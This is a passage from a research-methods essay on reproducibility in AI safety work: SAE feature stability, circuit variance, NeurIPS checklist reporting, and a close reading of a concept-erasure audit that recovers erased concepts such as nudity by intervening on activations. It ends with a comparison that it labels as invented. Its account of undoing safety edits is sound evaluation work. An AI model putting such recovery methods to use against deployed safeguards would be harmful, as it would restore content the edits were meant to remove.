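They also report a gain in steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of tests with the penalty and 6.3% without. But the 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features, because their automatic explanations weren't valid. If steering with those features would always have failed, the rate would be 72 in 900 tests, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

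### What an unstable feature means

If a team searches an image model's SAE dictionary for nudity and finds nothing, it cannot safely conclude that the model no longer represents nudity, because an SAE trained with a different seed may find the feature. This limits the use of SAEs for verifying safety properties, which some researchers hoped might be possible if SAEs listed every feature a model uses. Paulo and Belrose found features with clear and accurate explanations that had no counterpart in a second SAE, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that a set of SAE features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be read as a complete list of the model's true parts.

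Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend SAEs by showing that unstable features matter less on average. They switched off either a number of stable features or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Switching off the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to fragments of spelling.

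These are averages over ordinary text, and unsafe concepts are rare in ordinary data. A feature that fires only on nudity would hardly affect such an average, even if a team couldn't suppress nudity without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the features that matter for safety are stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but every cosine between them is 2/3 or −1/3, so no feature matches at a cutoff of 0.7.

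Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their GPT-2 dictionaries. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the unstable features of different SAEs spanned nearly the same space. They then reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this shows how instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

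The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both give evidence against treating a single feature as a natural part of the model, but neither shows that features are useless. A team can generate images to test whether suppressing a feature reduces nudity, and the effect can be real whether or not the feature is unique. Claiming that a dictionary contains every unsafe concept requires much more evidence than one SAE can provide.

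### How repeatability became an expectation

Interpretability researchers first asked whether a method's output depended on what the model had learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks with randomised weights. If a method gives the same map for both, the map can't be showing anything the trained network learned.

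In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a similar control to SAEs and found that those trained on randomly initialised language models could still receive plausible automatic explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and also measured feature stability. Explanations for the random model could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and repeating the training can reveal a failure that explanation scores do not show.

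Researchers studying circuits extended the question from random models to random samples of data. To find a circuit, they run the model on an input, replace one connection's activation with its value on a corrupted version of that input, and measure how much the output changes. They average this effect over many inputs and keep the connections with the largest averages. Exact measurement is slow, so most teams approximate the effects using gradients.

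In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) kept the language models fixed and resampled the inputs 100 times, so their results concern variation between datasets, not training seeds. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

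The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. On a task about comparing years, changing two settings of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared only three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so there was no reason to prefer one for its accuracy. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

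Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, present a method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. They attribute the variation from rephrased prompts to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different phrasings. If they are right, better estimation will not remove the variation from rephrasing, so a paper should say which phrasings its circuit covers.

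In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw on these findings to recommend reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, the share of dead features and the rate of duplicates. They also warn that few comparisons of SAE designs account for seeds.

### Evidence from image models

The SAE stability figures so far all come from language models. Jedryszek and Crook also trained SAEs directly on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and the weight penalty raised the share of matching live features from about 2% to 22.5%. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues tried to make dictionaries for large vision models more stable by anchoring features to typical points in the data. We can't tell from either result how stable a nudity feature in Stable Diffusion would be.

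The training data for diffusion SAEs are probably more repetitive than text. With one image for each of SAeUron's 81,600 training prompts, the SAE would train on about a billion activation vectors, as many as Gerasimov and colleagues used. But each image supplies 12,800 of them, from 256 positions at 50 denoising steps, and these are likely to resemble each other. It isn't obvious whether that makes the dictionaries more or less stable.

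Cassano and colleagues provide an indirect test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained several versions of SAEmnesia twice, once by fine-tuning an existing SAE and once from scratch. The table gives the average of three accuracies, for removing the target object, keeping other objects and keeping styles.

| Training signal | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Object and style labels, with a term to keep them separate | 91.5% | 90.9% |
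| Object and style labels | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Object labels only | 85.6% | 66.8% |

The first two versions performed about equally well with either dictionary, while the third lost 19 points. This shows that a method can work well with one dictionary and poorly with another, and that whether this happens depends on the training signal. The 19-point drop doesn't measure seed variation, because the two training procedures differed in more than the seed.

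Results can also change when the SAE stays the same. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron kept 90.1% accuracy on other objects, but Cassano and colleagues got 85.6% when they ran the released SAE. Different generation seeds or suppression settings might explain the gap.

### Testing and reporting a change of dictionary

The overall share of matched features is weak evidence about whether the one or two features that a safety method suppresses will reappear. The team should look for those features in every other dictionary. Even then, a few dictionaries give only a rough estimate of the reappearance rate. If a nudity feature from one SAE appears in all four others, the one-sided 95% lower bound on that rate is 47%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 matches in a row.

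A more useful test for safety work is whether suppressing the selected features still has an effect across dictionaries. For each dictionary, the team selects the features anew, tunes the suppression strength on validation prompts, and measures the ASR on the same test prompts and generation seeds. It also suppresses an equal number of randomly chosen features as a control. Cywiński and Deja found that even random SAE features carried some information about which object was in the image, so suppressing them might have some effect too.

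Suppose five dictionaries give ASRs of 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 14%. The mean is 6%, and the 95% t-interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.6%. A paper based on any one of the first four would have reported 5% or less and missed the failure. If all five instead had an ASR near 4% but shared only 30% of their features, the method would be reliable even though its features are not unique. A team with one dictionary, like Shi and colleagues in their audit, can make claims only about that dictionary.

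A paper that relies on SAE features should report:

- how many dictionaries the team trained, with which training seeds, and whether they saw the same activations in the same order
- the matching rule, and whether it used encoder directions, decoder directions or both
- the cutoff, and the share of features matched at that cutoff and at a stricter one
- the number of live features and the reconstruction error of each dictionary
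- how many of the other dictionaries contained each suppressed feature
- the ASR for each dictionary, beside the ASR after suppressing random features

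## What conferences and evaluation bodies ask for, and what authors supply

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, requires a checklist of 16 questions with every paper. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Question 7 is about statistical significance and question 8 is about compute. Reviewers see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper.

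### What questions 7 and 8 cover

In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) asks under question 7 whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "Yes" if at least the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state:

- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data
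- how they calculated the bars, and on what assumptions
- whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error

Error bars of one standard deviation are acceptable if the paper labels them as such. Authors should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

Question 8 asks for the hardware type, memory and running time needed to repeat each experiment. Authors should give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on preliminary or failed runs. A compute ledger like the one described earlier would contain all of this information.

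For the team with one edited model and 100 prompts, a good answer to question 7 would be: "Yes. The results table gives 95% intervals, which we calculated by resampling prompts. They cover the choice of prompts and generation seeds for one edited model, but not variation between edits." Readers then don't have to work out what the intervals cover from the methods section.

The guidelines omit three points that matter for image safety, so reviewers have to raise them separately. The guidelines for question 7 don't mention the number of runs, which affects how reliable an error bar is. Question 8 is about repeating the work, so authors can answer it fully without saying whether the methods they compare had the same number of attempts per unit. Neither question mentions detector errors.

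### What happens after a "No"

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but not for answering "No" to a question on it. The template describes that answer as "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and gives the example of a paper that omits error bars because they would take too much computation. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its main track handbook that a "No" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations.

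The template is stricter about questions 1 and 4, warning that a "No" to either will not be "perceived well". Question 1 covers whether the claims match the results and how far the results can be expected to generalise, and question 4 covers whether readers have enough information to reproduce them. A team that edited its model once can therefore answer "No" to question 7 without penalty, but it has a problem under question 1 if its abstract says that its method is safer than another. The reviewer can ask the team either to repeat the edit or to limit the claim to the model it tested. This is more useful than asking for error bars, which the team could produce by resampling images from the same model.

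Weak evidence can still lower a paper's score. The handbook's six-point scale lists inadequate reproducibility among the reasons for a 2 (reject), and limited evaluation as an example of a weakness at 3 and 4, the two borderline scores.

The template's general instructions allow "N/A" when a question doesn't apply or the information isn't available, but the guidelines for questions 7 and 8 reserve it for papers without experiments. If a paper with experiments has "N/A" for the question on error bars, a reviewer should read that as "No" and look for the reason.

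### How the rules arose

The checklist grew out of concern about unreliable results, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* had raised. Joelle Pineau, who co-wrote that paper, also helped run the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme's three parts: a code-sharing policy, a challenge to reproduce published papers, and the checklist. NeurIPS had tried out the checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers. In 2019 authors had to complete it twice, at submission and for the final version.

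The first answers showed how differently authors understood the questions. For 89% of the 6,743 submissions, authors said they described how the experiments were run, but for 36% they said error bars were not applicable. These figures add up to 125%, so authors must have given both answers for at least a quarter of submissions, or about 1,700 papers. Under the 2026 guidelines, that combination would be a mistake.

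The reproducibility challenge began at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, mostly as a final project for graduate courses. For the 2019 NeurIPS edition, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 reports. Pineau and colleagues found that a single reproducibility score didn't suit most of these studies, because some claims in a paper may hold up while others fail.

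ICLR asks less of authors than NeurIPS does. It encourages them to add a short, optional reproducibility statement that points readers to the code, proofs and experimental details. Authors choose what to include, so they can meet ICLR's standards for the statement without mentioning seeds.

The NeurIPS questions on error bars and compute had the same wording in 2024 and 2026. The main changes in 2026 concern where researchers can publish repeats of earlier work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, as it is now called, would become an official conference track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes this as an experiment and requires papers to first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Authors present the papers at the conference in Sydney in December, but the papers aren't included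 in the NeurIPS proceedings.

The track accepts replications of papers published at leading venues since 2025, whether they confirm the original findings, partly replicate them or fail to. Rusanovsky and colleagues' study of erased concepts appeared at CVPR 2025, so repeating it with new edit seeds would fit the scope whatever the result. Such a replication would be harder to publish at the main conference. The conference now has a category for negative results, but its reviewing guidelines require these to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question (NeurIPS, 2026).

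NeurIPS also has a track for evaluations and datasets, with a category for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations. NeurIPS (2026) requires code in this track when the main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a testing toolkit. Analytical papers can omit code if they include a reason, and reviewers must then judge whether they can assess the claims without it.

### A "No" and a "Yes" from 2026

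In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built harder versions of existing customer-service tests for language-model agents. They answered "No" to question 7. Their main table gives success rates without error bars, and they say that API fees for commercial models kept them from running more seeds.

Cost is a good reason not to make more runs, but calculating an interval from the existing results needs no further API calls. A reviewer can estimate one from the reported scores. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 82% and 94% on the original tests and between 28% and 61% on the new ones, so the smallest possible drop is 21 percentage points. The smallest of the three test sets has 50 tasks. If both scores came from single attempts at 50 independent tasks, the 95% interval for that drop would be about 4 to 38 points. The results therefore support the main finding,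 that the new tasks are harder for this model, even without error bars. They would not support a ranking of similar agents, because for two agents that each solve about half of 50 tasks, the interval for the difference extends about 20 points either side.

Keren and colleagues also argue that one of their measures, the share of tasks an agent solves in every one of several attempts, captures the variation between attempts. This measure does describe how consistent the agent is, but it is estimated from the same limited set of tasks, so it needs its own confidence interval.

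Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" in *Focal Reward*, which trains language models with a reward that gives more weight to the quality criteria a model has not yet met. In their justification, they say they averaged the main results over several evaluation runs, included error bars for most experiments, and did not repeat all the training runs with new seeds because of the cost. Their main results table has no error bars.

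In image-safety terms, the researchers drew new images from each edited model but did not repeat every edit. The missing source of variation matters most for their claim that their training method is better than others. Under the guidelines, "No" with the same justification would have been a more accurate answer. The justification is frank, though, and a reviewer who reads past the first word learns exactly what is missing.

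The new method still probably helps on average. Huang and colleagues tested three base models, trained each for general and for scientific tasks, and used two ways of setting the initial weights. This gives 12 pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differ only in whether they were trained with the new method. In all 12 pairs, the model trained with it has the higher average score. If the method had no effect and the pairs were independent, the chance of all 12 pointing the same way would be 2/2¹², or about 0.0005. The true probability is higher because the pairs share training data and a judge.

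The size of the gain is much less certain. For one base model, the new method averaged 1.38 points higher than its strongest competitor. If training runs varied with a standard deviation of only 1 point, most of that gain could be luck. Huang and colleagues say they will add repeated runs for the main comparison where feasible. A reviewer could reasonably ask for three runs of the new method and of its strongest competitor on the smallest model, which would take far less compute than repeating every experiment.

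Their answers to question 8 differ in a similar way. Keren and colleagues answered "No" because they hadn't reported the compute used for some supplementary experiments, although they reported it for building the tests and running each model. Huang and colleagues answered "Yes" and listed their graphics cards, training steps and time per step, but their justification includes neither a total for the project nor any failed runs. Keren and colleagues applied the guidelines more strictly, so counting "Yes" answers is a poor way to compare papers.

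### Four more kinds of "Yes"

Other papers have answered "Yes" to question 7 with very different evidence. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) plots the mean of 20 independent runs with error bars of 1.96 standard errors on either side. The exact multiplier for a 95% interval with 20 runs is 2.09, so these bars contain the true mean about 93.5% of the time, a difference too small to matter.

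*Local-Order Auxiliary Losses Can Improve Autoencoder Reconstruction* (2025) reports standard deviations across repeated training runs in its main table and across different portions of the validation data in one figure, with captions that distinguish the two. A reader who skipped the captions could easily misjudge the figure's bars. For the same 20 results, a bar of one standard deviation is about 2.3 times as long as a bar of 1.96 standard errors.

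*Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, answers "Yes" without any error bars. The analysis in question applies different grading rules to results that others had already published. The same inputs always give the same grades, so the paper reports exact counts and changes in ranking. These are enough to support a claim about the published results, but not about how the rankings would change if somebody ran the agents again.

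*Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion* comes closest to what an image-safety paper needs. It pairs results by image for its significance tests and separately reports a mean and standard deviation over five seeds. Reporting the two separately helps because the tests show whether a difference holds across images, while the seed check shows whether a result depends on one random draw.

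The checklist answer is mainly useful for finding the right page of the paper. For each main claim, a reviewer should find the table that supports it and check whether its error bars cover the sources of variation that the claim generalises over.

### Whether the answers are accurate

The 2019 programme included a partial check on authors' answers. About 40% of authors reported on submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have missed the code in some of the remaining 28.5%, so that figure doesn't measure how many answers were false. It does show that authors and reviewers can disagree even about whether a link exists. Deciding whether error bars are "correctly defined" takes more judgement, and Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the answers among the questions they could not settle.

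No well-known audit compares authors' answers about error bars with what their papers contain, and no well-known survey measures how often concept-erasure papers report error bars. The erasure papers discussed earlier vary a lot in what they report, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common error bars are in the field.

Automatic checking is possible but easy to fool. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, offered to NeurIPS authors, that used GPT-4 to compare each checklist answer with the paper. Authors submitted 234 papers to it. Over 70% of those who answered the follow-up survey found it useful, but there were only 78 responses, and people who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply. Of 52 respondents who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy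 and 14 said it was too strict.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could game the tool. They used a language model to rewrite the justifications without improving the papers, and the tool's assessments became significantly more lenient. Authors who submitted a paper twice also tended to write longer justifications the second time. Some may also have improved their papers, but longer justifications don't show that they did.

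### Whether checklists improve the evidence

The best evidence that the 2019 programme changed behaviour is the rise in the share of NeurIPS papers that linked to code in their final version, from fewer than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. However, the share at ICML, another large conference, was already 67% in 2019 under a policy that also encouraged sharing, so part of the increase probably reflects a wider trend. Pineau and colleagues themselves say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

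In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at language-processing conferences. They found that authors reported more summary statistics and hyperparameters after the conferences introduced the checklist. This supports the case for checklists, but authors filled in the responses themselves, so the data can't show whether the reporting was correct.

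Critics say that checklists produce compliance without better evidence, and some of the 2019 figures support them. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a submission. Reviewers reported that code was provided in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. Pineau and colleagues also cite a study that reproduced 63.5% of 255 papers. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that papers often leave out something important.

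Checklists seem to work best for things that are easy to provide and check, such as a link to code or the name of a graphics card. They do much less to encourage repeated edits, because they don't give a team the resources to run five edits instead of one. They can still make the team disclose the gap. Without question 7, Huang and colleagues might never have reported that they hadn't repeated all their training runs. NeurIPS should keep the question and add the number of runs to its guidelines.

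### What evaluation bodies recommend

Conferences ask in their checklists whether a paper has error bars but let authors choose the method. Some organisations that evaluate AI systems have gone further and proposed statistical models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The same distinction applies between the prompts a study tests and similar prompts it could have tested. NIST suggests estimating accuracy on the wider population with a mixed model, which treats the test questions as a sample.

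Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a related approach in *HiBayES* (2025), a framework for analysing evaluations whose results fall into nested groups, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They designed it partly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each. Both documents deal mainly with language models and agents, but the same kind of model suits image safety. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that edited model $i$ produces an unsafe image from prompt $j$, a simple version is

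$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + u_i + v_j$$

where $\mu$ sets the overall rate, $u_i$ is the effect of the edit and $v_j$ is the effect of the prompt. The logarithm keeps every rate between 0 and 1. The model assumes that the edit effects follow one bell curve and the prompt effects another, and it estimates the width of both from the data. The interval for a new edit or a new prompt then includes the variation between edits or prompts.

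Such models also pull extreme results from small groups towards the overall average. In the earlier example, seven of 48 images were positive, with counts of 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 in six scene types of eight images each, so the raw rates run from 0% to 50%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, a simplified version of the calculation adds four imaginary images at the overall rate of 14.6% to each scene type. The estimate for the worst scene type falls to (4 + 0.58)/12, or 38%, and the estimate for a scene type with no positives rises to 0.58/12, or 5%. The 5% estimate is more believable than zero because eight images are far too few to show that a scene type is safe.

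METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses resampling instead. To put intervals on its estimates of the length of task an agent can complete, it resamples families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This three-level cluster bootstrap needs fewer assumptions than a hierarchical model but more groups. Miller's recommendations on error bars came from Anthropic, an AI company, but they are advice for people who run evaluations and don't show what companies put in their own reports.

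None of these methods can replace missing runs. A Bayesian model fitted to a single edit will still return an interval for the next one, but the width of that interval will come from the team's starting assumptions, so a reviewer should ask what those assumptions were.

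## A published audit read item by item, and a model report

A checklist answer can't replace a close reading of a paper's methods and appendix. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by Shi and colleagues is a good paper to practise on because its appendix records many decisions that most papers leave out, including several that count against its results.

The audit changes an edited model's internal activity, but not the prompt or weights, and checks whether the erased concept appears more often than after a random change of the same size.

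### The design

| Item | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Concepts | 13: four objects, four artistic styles, four characters or logos, and nudity |
| Erasure methods | 6, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Pairs of concept and method | 78 possible, 67 audited |
| Prompts per concept | Five scene groups with four prompts each |
| Generation seeds | Ten, shared across the discovery, tuning and test scenes |
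| Use of the scene groups | Three to build the intervention, one to tune it, one to test it |
| Test units | 16 to 40 per pair |
| Pass rule | p below 0.05, and a success rate at least 20 points above the random control's |

Each pair starts with 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 candidate units. A unit is eligible only if the original model draws the concept but doesn't draw it for a matching prompt about something else, and the edited model suppresses it. Eleven pairs had too few eligible units, mainly because the edit hadn't removed the concept. Across all 78 pairs, the edited model still drew the concept in 21% of the 15,600 candidate units.

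The pass counts leave out those cases, which are the simplest failures of erasure. A pass means that a seemingly successful edit could be partly undone, so the share of passes is not the share of edits that fail.

The 22 passes reported earlier came from the "contrast" rule for choosing where in the network to intervene, and the 37 came from the "rel" rule. Forty pairs passed under at least one rule, and 19 passed under both. Under both rules, objects and nudity passed far more often than styles, characters and logos. With contrast, 19 of 28 object and nudity pairs passed, compared with 3 of 39 style, character and logo pairs. With rel, the counts were 25 of 28 and 12 of 39.

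Individual verdicts are less stable because the test sets are small. The pair of Stormtroopers and the erasure method ESD-x passed under contrast with 5 positives in 23 images, while the control had none. With 4 positives, the gain would have been 17 points and the pair would have failed. Two more of the 22 passes each depended on a single image.

### Choices made after seeing the results

An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers made all their choices about it before seeing the test results, and exploratory if they made some of them afterwards. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) borrows the phrase "garden of forking paths" for exploratory analysis, where researchers make many small decisions by common sense and by looking at the data. These decisions bias the result if different data would have led to different choices, even if the researchers don't try every path.

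Researchers explore to find things worth testing, but Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that the flexibility of exploration can inflate effects and produce false positives. *Position* (2024), a paper on empirical research in machine learning, argues that most such research is exploratory but presented as confirmatory, because the experiments usually appear in the paper that introduces a new method. Shi and colleagues instead call their whole set of 67 pairs exploratory, including its p-values, and disclose the choices that made it so.

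The most instructive disclosure concerns cats erased with UCE, a method that computes new weights from a formula. While developing the audit on this pair, the audit team replaced a mean with a median in one step because the median succeeded on one more image in the tuning data. On the test set, the median succeeded on 1 of 40 images where the mean had succeeded on 4, so the team switched back, which made the test set part of the tuning. The test result was also weak evidence for switching back, since a drop from 4 to 1 has an exact p-value of at least 0.25. The team later required a significant paired improvement on the tuning data before adopting any change, and the median would have failed that requirement (p = 0.83).

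The rel audits reused test scenes on which contrast had already been scored. The first six rel reruns were all on styles and characters, where contrast had found little. Each rel intervention was still built and tuned without test images, so this reuse is a milder problem than training on the test set. But the decision to try rel came after contrast had been scored, and new scenes might have given fewer than 37 passes.

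Shi and colleagues changed the eligibility threshold for the painter Kirchner after looking at the number of eligible test units, because the original threshold left too few. This late change did no harm, since none of the five Kirchner pairs passed and adding them lowered the overall pass rate from 40 of 62 to 40 of 67. Some early calibration files were deleted, so the only evidence for the order of events is in the remaining logs.

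A further criterion is that a recovered image must keep the rest of the requested scene. Shi and colleagues settled its final form after inspecting 11 audits. They report that 28 of the 37 passes under rel met it, compared with 35 under a looser cutoff and 25 under a stricter one, so readers can see how much the choice of cutoff matters.

The audit's last disclosure is that it trained only one sparse autoencoder, with one training seed, at each site in the network. Nobody knows how many of the 40 pairs would pass with newly trained autoencoders. Regenerating the images changed success rates by only 0.004 on average (0.10 at most), but that check used the same autoencoders.

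*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) disputes that the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory results matters. It argues that if "confirmatory" just means "preregistered", then calling confirmatory results more credible is circular, and that what the researchers knew beforehand has no bearing on what the data show. The label does prove little by itself, as the Kirchner example shows. However, the number of analyses a team tried, and its reason for reporting one of them, affect how often a result this good would turn up by chance. A list of the late choices is more useful than the label because readers can judge each choice.

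Other teams have used stronger protection. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the code would not open the test data unless the registered plan was in place and unmodified. The paper labels its results as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports two departures from its registered plan. The plan was to evaluate nothing until all sixty training runs were complete, but the software scored each model as its run finished. The researchers also saw results before they corrected a denominator.

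### The fresh test

For cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues also fixed the intervention and the cutoffs before generating new images. In this test, discussed earlier, 7 of 48 images were positive, against none for the random control. That gain of 14.6 points is below their own 20-point margin.

| | Exploratory result | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One group, close-ups | Six new groups |
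| Eligibility filter | Yes | No |
| Edited model | Original checkpoint | Rebuilt from public weights |
| Positives, original model | 38/38 | 21/48 |
| Positives, random control | 0/38 | 0/48 |
| Positives, intervention | 29/38 (76%) | 7/48 (15%) |

The fall from 76% to 15% exaggerates how far the result shrank. The exploratory test was filtered to include only units on which the original model had drawn a detectable cat. In the fresh test, the detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images, and an intervention is unlikely to do better than the original model. If all seven recovered cats came from those 21 units, the comparable rate would be 33%.

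The filter therefore can't explain the whole gap. The scenes probably account for some of it, since a detector should easily find a cat that fills the frame in a close-up. The rebuilt model may also behave differently, because the team no longer had the original checkpoint or its autoencoders. The earlier result may also have been partly luck. A pilot on the same pair, with an earlier version of the code and a weaker intervention, had given 4 of 40, so 76% is the highest of three quite different figures.

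It also helps to check which parts of a test were new. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) is careful to make this distinction in its own confirmatory run, which used new training seeds but the same documents. The cat test used new scenes, new images and a new edited model, but the same pair of concept and erasure method on which Shi and colleagues had developed their settings. The result therefore provides little evidence about the other 66 pairs.

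The plan was also incomplete. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires a primary outcome, a statistical test and a decision rule for every confirmatory analysis. The description of the cat test specifies none of these in advance. The average detector score and the count of positives both favour the intervention, but only the count can be compared with the 20-point margin, so it matters which was meant to be the primary outcome.

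Human ratings provide a separate check on the detector, which can respond to a patch of fur, as images in the paper show. Three people judged 80 images of this pair, 20 per condition, on whether the cat was recognisable and whether the rest of the scene matched the prompt. At least two raters endorsed every criterion for 10 of 20 images with the intervention, 1 of 20 with the random control and 16 of 20 from the original model. The intervention and the random control did equally well on the scene criteria, so the intervention didn't bring back cats by damaging the rest of the picture.

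Shi and colleagues don't say how they chose the 80 images, whether the raters knew which condition an image came from, or how often the raters disagreed. The sampling matters most. The raters recognised a cat in 60% of the intervention's images, while the detector found a cat in 15%. If the 80 images were a random sample from the fresh test, the detector must be missing most of the cats. If they came from somewhere else, or the team picked them for clarity, the two rates aren't comparable.

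There is good evidence that this intervention brings back cats after a UCE edit more often than a random intervention does. There is fairly good evidence that objects and nudity are easier to bring back than styles and characters, because that pattern is large and holds under both rules. The evidence doesn't support any precise recovery rate or a ranking of the six erasure methods. It also doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the intervention carries information from the original model, as the paper points out. The most useful next experiment would repeat the fresh test on about ten other pairs, with a decision rule fixed in advance and several autoencoders for each pair.

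### A model report

The comparison below and all its measurements are invented. A team wants to know whether erasure method A removes nudity more reliably than method B. The first table splits the methods paragraph into parts and lists the question each part answers.

| Methods paragraph (invented) | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| We edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 five times with each method, using edit seeds 1 to 5. | How many times did the team repeat the edit? |
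| We ran every edited model on the same 200 prompts, which we drew at random from a public list of 2,000. | Which requests do the prompts represent? |
| Each edited model made five images per prompt, so there are 1,000 images per model and 5,000 per method. | How large is the test? |
| Every prompt had its own generation seeds. The first edit of A shared them with the first edit of B, the second with the second, and so on. | Did both methods start from the same noise? |
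| We made one image per unit and kept them all. | How many attempts did each unit get, and did a filter remove any? |
| NudeNet flagged an image if any of five exposed-body-part classes scored above 0.6. | What counts as unsafe? |
| The unedited model, run with the first edit's seeds, gave 460 flagged images out of 1,000. | Do these prompts produce nudity without an edit? |
| Before the test, we tried eight settings of each method on 40 other prompts with other seeds. | Did both methods get the same tuning, on separate data? |
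| We then registered the settings, the cutoff and one decision rule. We would call a method safer if its mean ASR was at least 2 points lower, with p below 0.05. | Is the main analysis confirmatory? |
| We departed from the plan once. A bug gave every image from A's third edit the same seed. We had seen that model's ASR (3.9%) before we regenerated its images (4.2%). | What did the team change after seeing results? |
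| Two raters, who didn't know which model had made an image, labelled all 635 flagged images and 2,000 random unflagged ones (200 per model). Both called 491 unsafe and 2,083 safe. A third rater settled the other 61. | How often is the detector wrong, and how often do people disagree? |
| Our intervals treat each edited model as one observation. The p-value comes from a permutation test on the ten edited models. | What do the error bars cover? |

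The results table starts with the raw counts for each edit, so that readers can redo the analysis.

| Result (invented) | Method A | Method B | B minus A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images per 1,000, edits 1 to 5 | 38, 54, 42, 31, 45 | 83, 66, 117, 71, 88 | | How much do edits differ? |
| Flagged images in total | 210/5,000 | 425/5,000 | | What are the counts behind the rates? |
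| Mean ASR (standard deviation between edits) | 4.2% (0.9) | 8.5% (2.0) | 4.3 points, p = 0.008 | Which method did better, and by how much? |
| 95% interval, new edits, same prompts | 3.1% to 5.3% | 6.0% to 11.0% | 1.9 to 6.7 points | How might the result change if someone repeated the edits? |
| 95% interval, new edits, similar prompts | 2.4% to 6.0% | 5.5% to 11.5% | 1.5 to 7.1 points | How might it change with other prompts too? |
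| Prompts with at least one flagged image | 49/200 | 86/200 | | Do a few prompts cause most of the flags? |
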